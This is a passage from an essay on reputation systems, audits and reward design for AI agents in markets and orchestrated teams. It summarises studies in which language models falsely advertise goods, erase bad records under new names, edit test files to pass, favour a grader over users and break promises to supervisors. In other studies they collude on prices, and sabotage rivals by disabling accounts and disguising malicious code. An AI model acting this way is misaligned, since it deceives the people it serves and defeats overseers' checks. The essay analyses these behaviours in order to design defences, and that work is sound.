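Friedman and Resnick also considered names that are free but impossible to replace, with a trusted body issuing each person one name per market. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can start any number of agents. All of an owner's agents would then share one reputation, so a bad agent would damage the reputation of the good ones. A company could still evade the rule by setting up subsidiaries, although that costs more than generating a key.

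### Invented reviewers

An owner with many names can also use some of them to praise the others. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The same names can leave bad reviews for competitors.

In DRF's peer ratings, no agent can rate its own solution, and each rating is weighted by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the rater's reputation. This gives reputable raters more influence, but not much more. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 has a weight of 1.65, and an established agent with 0.9 has 2.46. Three newcomers (4.95 in total) therefore outweigh two established agents (4.92), so an owner could take control of a small panel by registering a few extra agents.

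Lou and colleagues didn't test DRF against such attacks. They ran teams of 6, 12 or 18 agents on the model DeepSeek-R1 and prompted each agent to show low, medium or high ability. Over 30 coding problems, the reputations of the strong agents rose and those of the weak agents fell. When each system could choose three of 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9% of coding problems and the best rival solved 88.3%. This is evidence that peer ratings can separate strong agents from weak ones when the weak ones don't try to hide their low ability.

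In DRF, Lou and colleagues also exempt agents with a reputation above 0.9 from further reputation checks, which could make hiding worthwhile. With the default settings, an agent that scores 0.9 on every task reaches that level after 18 tasks and could then stop trying. However, the published algorithm seems to keep updating exempt agents' reputations, so the exemption may be narrower than it sounds.

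An agent's owner can get around a rule that only paying clients may leave reviews by paying its own agent for fake jobs. If the market charges a 2% fee, ten fake jobs worth 100 each cost the owner 20 and would raise the value-weighted score in the earlier example from 33% to 91%. Weighting by value helps against an agent that fails one large job, but it does little here because the owner chooses the value of the fake jobs.

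The safest evidence is the orchestrator's own results, followed by those of clients it has good reason to trust. Ignoring unknown reviewers defeats most invented ones, but it also discards honest reviews from new clients. An orchestrator that rarely hires outside agents loses the most, because it has few results of its own. Real agents with different owners can also agree to praise one another, and checking that each reviewer is a separate party won't stop them.

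### What model sellers did in a simulated market

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would find such weaknesses on their own. They ran a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, five times, for ten rounds each. Sellers could make high-quality goods for 4 and sell them for 8, or make low-quality goods for 2 and sell them for 3. They could also advertise low-quality goods as high-quality and make a profit of 6, compared with 4 for selling high-quality goods honestly. Buyers found out the true quality after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating.

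Sellers were told to maximise profit. They weren't told to deceive, but the examples in their instructions included the profit from false advertising. In every round, each seller also answered five interview questions about weaknesses in the reputation system.

| Weakness | What the question offered | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the market | Selling low quality in a final round | 100% |
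| New name | Erasing many bad reviews by starting again | 63.4% |
| No history yet | Selling low quality before buyers know the seller | 43.4% |
| Reputation built cheaply | Cutting prices to gain a high score quickly | 23.2% |
| Delayed ratings | Acting dishonestly before ratings appear | 16.2% |

These percentages measure stated intent, so the 63.4% is not the share of sellers that changed their names. The questions were also partly hypothetical. The one about new names described every seller as having many bad reviews because of past fraud, even sellers that had none. The one about cutting prices was about something sellers couldn't do, because the market fixed all prices.

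Lei and colleagues counted the sellers' actions separately from their talk about exploiting the system. Sellers restarted with a clean record 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, and 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. The models therefore did exploit the system, but we don't know how many of the restarts followed bad ratings.

Sellers in this market also had no financial reason to protect their ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, including goods from sellers with bad reviews. With a budget of 18 per round, a seller could make nine low-quality units and earn 54 by lying, or make four high-quality units and earn 16 honestly. A purely profit-seeking seller would have lied every time. GPT-4o lied on about a quarter of units, which is as much a sign of restraint as of exploitation. The experiment also didn't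 test how well ratings work when customers act on them.

The answers about the final round point to a general limit on reputation, though. It deters cheating only through the prospect of losing future work, so it doesn't deter an agent whose owner is about to retire it. The orchestrator can withhold part of the payment, or keep a deposit, until there has been time to find faults in the last job.

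### A penalty that forgives some complaints

In the market studied in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, ratings did affect sales. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for a platform that can't check sellers' claims and sees only complaints, some from customers who weren't misled. A penalty proportional to complaints would also punish honest sellers. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake, and each round the seller loses 0.05 points of reputation and recovers 20% of the distance to a perfect score of 1. Its reputation settles at 0.75.

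Their penalty ignores complaints up to an allowance:

penalty = c × (1 + k × reputation) × (complaint rate − allowance).

The penalty is zero when the complaint rate is below the allowance. The constant c scales the penalty, and k makes it harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues included k because they assume customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same amount of lying leads to fewer complaints. With their allowance of 7.5% and k = 3.6, a seller with a 12.5% complaint rate loses 0.23 × c at a perfect reputation and 0.14 × c at a reputation of 0.5.

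Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty. They kept 89 to 96% under the five other penalties, including 96% under one based on a moving average. The new penalty also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested.

The allowance lets a seller get away with a small amount of lying. Yang and colleagues calculated that a seller who exploited it perfectly could cause a harm of 0.023, on a scale where 1 means every buyer is misled. If only 30% of misled buyers complained, this would rise to 0.088. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the allowance, the models invented 47 to 77% of the features they added. This was far more than the allowance covers, and the models' reputations collapsed. More capable models might exploit it better.

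The platform can estimate the allowance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers lie, their complaint rate could become the standard unless the platform bases its estimate on an even smaller group. These tests used simulated complaints with assumed rates, so a real platform would have to measure its own rates.

The penalty mainly protected buyers by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers. On its own, it barely changed how much they lied. Sellers lied much less only when they also saw the short note described earlier. When the note appeared only in rounds after a fall in the rating, sellers became honest while their ratings were falling and lied again once the ratings recovered. When it stayed in view after the first fall, the share of invented features dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points with the two models that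 lied most, and by 17 and 34 points with the others. An orchestrator that wants to change an outside agent's behaviour may therefore have to make sure that the agent, or its owner, notices and remembers the penalty.

### Random audits

Complaints depend on customers noticing a fault. An orchestrator can instead pick finished jobs at random and check them thoroughly. Suppose cheating gains an agent 2 and costs it 20 if an audit catches it. With an audit rate of q, cheating is worth on average

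2 − 20 × q,

which is negative when q is above 10%. If a thorough check costs 1, auditing 10% of jobs costs 0.1 per job, a tenth of the cost of checking everything.

The agent mustn't be able to predict which jobs the orchestrator will audit, or it will cheat only on the others. If audits catch only half the cheating in the jobs they check, the required audit rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If audits wrongly fail 1% of honest work, an honest agent audited at the 10% rate loses an average of 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.02 per job.

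Raising the penalty to 200 would reduce the required audit rate to 1%, but only if the agent stands to lose 200. An agent that can abandon its name loses at most its deposit plus whatever the name was worth. If it has paid no deposit and newcomers are treated as well as established agents, it loses nothing, and no audit rate will deter it. Audits therefore depend on the same disadvantages for newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described.

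Lei and colleagues tested a version in which buyers do the auditing. A seller could stake 8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer received the stake. Lying earns the seller 2 more per unit than honesty, so they calculate that lying becomes unprofitable when buyers challenge more than 2 / 8 = 25% of false claims.

That compares one unit with one unit. If stakes don't come out of the production budget, a seller can choose between nine false units and four honest ones, and lying pays less only when

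9 × (6 − 8 × q) < 16,

which requires a challenge rate above 53%. Buyers had good reason to reach it, since a successful challenge earned them 7.

Adding the stakes cut false high-quality sales from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Some false sales remained, partly because staking was voluntary and a dishonest seller could leave its goods without a stake. In another test, the researchers posted a message to sellers about a price war. False sales then averaged 8.0 per run with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much over five runs.

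### When one operator controls every subagent

Most of these defences are unnecessary if the orchestrator's operator also owns the planner, coder and checker. The operator issues the names, so no subagent can return under a new one, and newcomers don't need to be treated worse until they prove themselves. The operator can give a new set-up plenty of trial work and rely on the bonus for uncertainty. Deposits and entry fees would only move the operator's own money around. Outsiders can't invent reviews because the operator's own verifiers produce them.

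An ordinary database that the subagents can't edit is enough, so a permanent public ledger is also unnecessary. Lou and colleagues avoided a blockchain because of the extra cost and delay. Kumal and colleagues measured only 5.5 milliseconds for a reputation update, but they used a local test network and left measuring performance on a public one for future work.

The operator still has to correct its records for how it assigned past tasks, and 50 successes on trivial tasks are poor evidence that an agent can handle a database migration, no matter who owns the agent. A moving average still helps the operator notice when a subagent has got worse after an update. But the operator can choose λ only for accuracy, without considering how long a cheat could exploit the delay.

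Random audits can't deter a copy of a model that sees no score and gains nothing from one, but they still show how often its mistakes slip past the usual tests. If the operator also trains the model on its scores, the 10% rule applies to the reward. A shortcut that adds 2 to the reward, but subtracts 20 when an audit finds it, will on average earn less than honest work once the operator audits more than one job in ten.

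## Rewarding subagents that share one outcome

A penalty for cheating works only if the operator can tell which agent cheated. When several subagents share one result, the operator often can't tell, but still has to decide how to reward each of them.

### What payment can mean

An AI agent can receive training reward, future work, a larger computing budget, or money for its owner. A larger computing budget is useful only to an agent with work left to do, and it can go to the wrong agent. For example, a coding agent that earns extra tokens by fixing easy bugs probably needs them least.

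A trainer can create any amount of training reward, so it can give the planner, the coder and the checker 1 point each for a single fix. Jobs, tokens and dollars are limited, and ten jobs that go to one coder can't go to another. The best-known result on paying teams is about dividing a limited amount.

### Why sharing the output weakens effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that a team can't get the best effort from its members by dividing its whole output among them. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on that article, spells out the premises:

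1. At least two agents each choose how much effort to make.
2. More effort by any agent always raises output, at a constant or falling rate.
3. Each agent cares only about its pay minus the cost of its effort, and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
4. Nobody can observe effort, only the team's total output, so pay can depend on nothing else.
5. The agents' pay adds up to exactly the output, however large or small it is.
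6. The best combination of efforts includes some from every agent and produces more than it costs.

Under these conditions, any rule for dividing the output leaves at least one agent better off doing less than the best amount of work. When every agent does the best amount, the last bit of work costs each agent as much as it adds to output. Suppose one agent in a team of two slacks and output falls by 0.01. That agent saves about 0.01 in effort. Since nobody knows which agent slacked, the rule must cut each one's pay by at least 0.01 to deter both, or 0.02 in total, but the team has only 0.01 less to share.

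For a full example, let the two agents' efforts be e₁ and e₂, their output e₁ + e₂, and the cost to each agent half the square of its effort. The surplus is

e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2.

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs the agent e, so each agent should increase its effort until e = 1. Output is then 2, the total cost is 1 and the surplus is 1.

If they split the output equally, the first agent gets

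(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2.

Each agent now receives only half of what its extra effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, total cost to 0.25 and surplus to 0.75. Each agent gets 0.375, though each would get 0.5 if both made full effort. But if one makes full effort, the other gets 0.625 by keeping its effort at 0.5.

The loss grows with team size. Ten agents with equal shares each make an effort of 0.1, which produces a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

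### Paying each agent the whole output

The orchestrator can restore full effort by giving up the fifth premise. Suppose it pays each agent the whole output less a fixed charge of 1. The first agent then gets

e₁ + e₂ − 1 − e₁²/2.

Each agent now earns the full 1 that an extra unit of its effort produces, so its best choice is e = 1, whatever the other agent does. Each agent receives 2 − 1 = 1, and the total pay of 2 equals the output.

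The agents' total pay equals output only at full effort. If output falls to 1.5, each agent gets 0.5 and another 0.5 is left over. In a partnership, nobody outside the team can take the leftover money, so the partners would have to destroy it. Once the work is done, they would rather share it, and if they expect to share it, each partner again gains by slacking. An orchestrator outside the team can keep the money. Holmstrom concludes that this is a reason to have a principal (the party that hires and pays the agents), and that it gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

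However, the orchestrator now benefits when the team fails, because it keeps 2 minus the output. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) uses this problem to explain why such schemes are less common than active monitoring. Suppose the orchestrator in the example gives the first agent instructions so vague that the agent produces nothing. Output falls to 1, both agents get nothing, and the orchestrator keeps 1. An owner who accepts such a contract should therefore ask for the instructions and the trace.

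The scheme also requires agents to pay when output is low. If output falls to 0.5, each owes the orchestrator 0.5, and an owner who hasn't put down a deposit might refuse to pay. Border describes a version without fines, in which each agent gets a bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. A bonus of 0.6 is enough here, because full effort costs 0.5. But an agent that expects the other to do nothing would have to make an effort of 2, which costs 2, to earn 0.6, so both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

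An owner that dislikes risk may also respond differently. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work for risk-averse agents. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low and still pays out exactly what the team produced, can sometimes keep them at full effort.

Training reward has none of these problems. The trainer can give every agent the team's full reward without anyone having to supply the extra, and standard training maximises average reward without regard to risk.

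### Why difference rewards have the same effect

A difference reward, the team's result minus the result without the agent, is also the whole output less a charge. In the example, the first agent gets

(e₁ + e₂) − e₂ = e₁.

The amount subtracted is e₂, which the first agent can't change, so extra effort again earns it the full 1. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. A reward is "factored" if, for any fixed choices by the other agents, it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's result does. Subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own action never changes that order.

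The difference reward is less noisy than a fixed charge. If the second agent's output varies between 0 and 2 for reasons unrelated to the first agent, a reward based on the whole output varies by 2 even when the first agent does nothing differently, while the difference reward stays the same. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a method that estimates a similar kind of credit from runs already collected. On a Python coding task, it reduced the reward lost during training by 61% compared with giving every agent the team's reward.

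Difference rewards may be too expensive to pay in money. In the bug-fixing team, they added up to 1.4, while the team succeeded 90% of the time. If a fix is worth $100, the team earns an average of $90 per job and the difference rewards cost $140. To cover the shortfall, the orchestrator can deduct a fixed $50 per job from the agents' rewards, split among them in any way, without affecting their incentives.

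Splitting the result according to Shapley value keeps total rewards from exceeding the result's value, but it can weaken incentives. Suppose the planner can write a more careful plan that raises the full team's success rate from 90% to 96% and doesn't help any smaller team. The extra care is worthwhile for the planner only if its reward rises by more than 0.03. Its difference reward rises by 0.06, so it has reason to write the better plan. Its Shapley value rises by only 0.02, too little to justify the extra care, because it shares the gain equally with the other two subagents.

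An agent can also raise its difference reward by making the team perform worse without it. For example, a planner might keep key facts in its private notes so that the coder can't continue alone. This works if the harness removes the planner halfway through the job, but not if the comparison run excludes it from the start, because then the team never relies on those notes.

### What effort means for a model

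A model doesn't get tired, so it has no natural equivalent of the burden of effort in Holmstrom's example. The closest equivalent is computation: how long it reasons, how many files it reads and how many checks it runs. Computation is a burden to the agent only if training penalises tokens, the owner pays for them, or the agent has a limited budget for several jobs.

Unless agents are penalised for using computation, the size of an agent's share of the team's reward doesn't matter. An agent that maximises half of the reward makes the same choices as one that maximises all of it. GRPO produces identical updates in the two cases because it rescales the rewards within each group. Noisy credit may still make an agent lazy in training.

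A token penalty changes this. Suppose an extra check by the coder raises the team's success rate by 10 percentage points but adds 0.07 to the coder's penalty. If the coder receives the team's whole reward of 1, the check changes its average reward by 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. If it receives half, the change is 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02, so training discourages the check even though its benefit to the team exceeds the penalty. The operator can avoid this problem by subtracting the whole team's token penalty from the shared reward, then giving every agent the full net reward.

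An outside agent's effort depends largely on how much its owner spends. An owner who gets a small share of the result may switch to a cheaper model or a lower reasoning setting, much as a partner in Holmstrom's example works less.

The fourth premise fails for an operator that runs its own subagents, because the harness can count the tokens they use. But token counts measure computation, not useful work, so an agent rewarded for using more tokens could increase its reward by rereading the same file. For subagents that nobody trains or pays, the operator can set the reasoning level directly and ask for the checks it wants.

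### Rewarding only what the tests measure

So far we have assumed that the output is exactly what the operator wants. Usually the orchestrator can measure only part of what the operator wants, and stronger incentives may then do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent that divides its attention among several tasks. Paying more for one task makes the agent work harder on it, but also draws attention away from the others.

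Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

A coder that earns its reward by passing tests faces the same choice. Suppose it has 100,000 tokens for a job and can spend them on passing the tests or on making the code easy to maintain. The value of each kind of work is the square root of the number of thousands of tokens it gets. With a flat fee and an instruction to do both, the coder spends 64,000 on the tests and 36,000 on maintainability:

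√64 + √36 = 8 + 6 = 14.

If only passed tests count, it spends everything on them:

√100 + √0 = 10 + 0 = 10.

The test score rises from 8 to 10 while the value of the work falls from 14 to 10. An operator who sees only the score would consider the new reward a success. A difference reward based on the same tests would give the coder an even clearer incentive to do the wrong thing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases, even when some tasks can be measured well. Their result assumes that the agent will do reasonable work without a bonus. A language model that follows instructions often will, so an operator shouldn't assume that every subagent needs a reward.

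They also recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure, and giving strong incentives only for the easily measured ones. An operator could reward one agent based on how much faster it makes a slow function, and give another a fixed reward for writing the documentation. Maintainability can't be separated this way, because the agent that writes the code also determines how easy it is to read.

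Restrictions can also replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict outside activities most when it can't measure the main work well. The obvious restriction for the coder is to remove its permission to edit the test files. It then can't pass by changing the tests, though it can still write code that handles only the tested cases.

### Models that side with their grader

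Training on test results might also change what a model aims for in general. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

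They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops (two ways of building a list in Python). For the other, they implied the reverse. If both copies write what their grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that aims to please users might otherwise treat the grader's preferences as theirs. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

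Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

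In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time when they implied the opposite. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

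The most relevant result for a coder rewarded for passing tests comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained with that reward, both of which had learned to edit the test files. In the list-writing test, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, training raised the shift from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention test files, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to edit them.

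The evidence for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways, and an influence that Højmark and colleagues didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so finding no effect in a new model wouldn't prove much. In tests on models trained to please a known party, the method correctly identified the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

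The study did not involve an orchestrator, so we don't know whether a subagent would treat an orchestrator's score like a grader's verdict. An operator that trains subagents on a verifier's results can still apply the idea by testing them on jobs where the verifier rewards something other than what the user wants.

### Ranking subagents against one another

An orchestrator that doesn't know what score to expect on a task might reward whichever subagent does best. Comparing subagents can show how hard the task was. If every coder fails, the task was probably hard, and no single coder deserves the blame. But Holmstrom found that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparison is valuable only for this information.

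The drawback is that a subagent can also win by making its rivals do worse. Suppose two coders compete for a prize of 10, and each can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points by spending an hour either improving its own code or breaking its rival's. Either choice raises the coder's expected reward by 1, but breaking the rival's code harms the operator. A coder can also hurt its rival without spending any time, by not reporting a bug in shared code.

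Rankings can also reward collusion. If the coders are equally good, each wins 5 on average. If both do extra work that lowers each one's payoff by 2, each still wins half the time and ends up with 3, so both would be better off agreeing not to do it. The agreement may not last, since a coder that secretly does the extra work and wins 80% of the time gets 8 − 2 = 6 instead of 5.

GRPO also compares runs with one another, but an agent can't sabotage another run when the runs can't interact. Sabotage becomes possible when ranked subagents share files, messages or a computing budget.

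The nearest direct test is a debate experiment in *The Hunger Game Debate*, where Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models of the time that only one could win and that the losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a score for boasting, flattery, inflammatory language and personal attacks rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18, while a score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On search questions with definite answers, the share answered correctly fell from 24% to 20%.

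A neutral judge that commented after each round reduced the bad behaviour, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%. The competition existed only in the prompt, and the models could attack one another only in words.

Two of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 gave agents more freedom. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers that compete hard also end up at the same price, close to cost. But the experiment is a good reason for an orchestrator that runs auctions to keep bids sealed.

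Copies of one model don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time.

In the other experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution.

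In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest for the fastest program. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The others accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. An orchestrator that ranks its subagents should therefore choose the measure rather than let them choose it.

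The sellers competed for profit in a market, and the three programmers had instructions that couldn't all be carried out, so neither experiment tested ranked subagents under an orchestrator. The experiments show that current models can collude and sabotage when their goals conflict, but they don't measure how often a ranking would lead models to do so.

### Absolute, relative and team rewards

An absolute reward depends on how well each agent's own work meets a fixed standard, a relative reward depends on how that work compares with other agents' work, and a team reward depends on the shared result.

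| Reward | What it encourages | What it can go wrong on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: own work against a standard | Good work on whatever the standard measures | Helping teammates, unmeasured quality | A verifier for each part and a fair standard for each kind of task |
| Relative: rank among agents | Doing better than rivals | Sabotage, withheld information, agreements to do less | Comparable tasks, separate workspaces and a measure the agents can't choose |
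| Team: equal share | Helping, but with too little costly effort | Free-riding, especially in large teams | Only the team's result |
| Team: whole result less a fixed charge | Helping and full effort | Noise from teammates, a payer that gains from failure | Someone outside the team to cover the difference |
| Team: difference reward | Helping and full effort, with less noise | Agents that make themselves indispensable | An estimate of the result without each agent |

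When one operator trains a planner, coder and checker together, rewarding each of them for the whole team's result is a reasonable starting point, because training rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. If noise slows learning, the operator can switch to difference rewards, provided it has the compute for the re-runs. An outside specialist whose part has its own reliable check is better suited to absolute pay, since its owner then doesn't bear the risk of other agents' mistakes. If the specialist also has to help the others, as when a security reviewer must explain a flaw to the coder, the orchestrator can add a bonus for the team's success.
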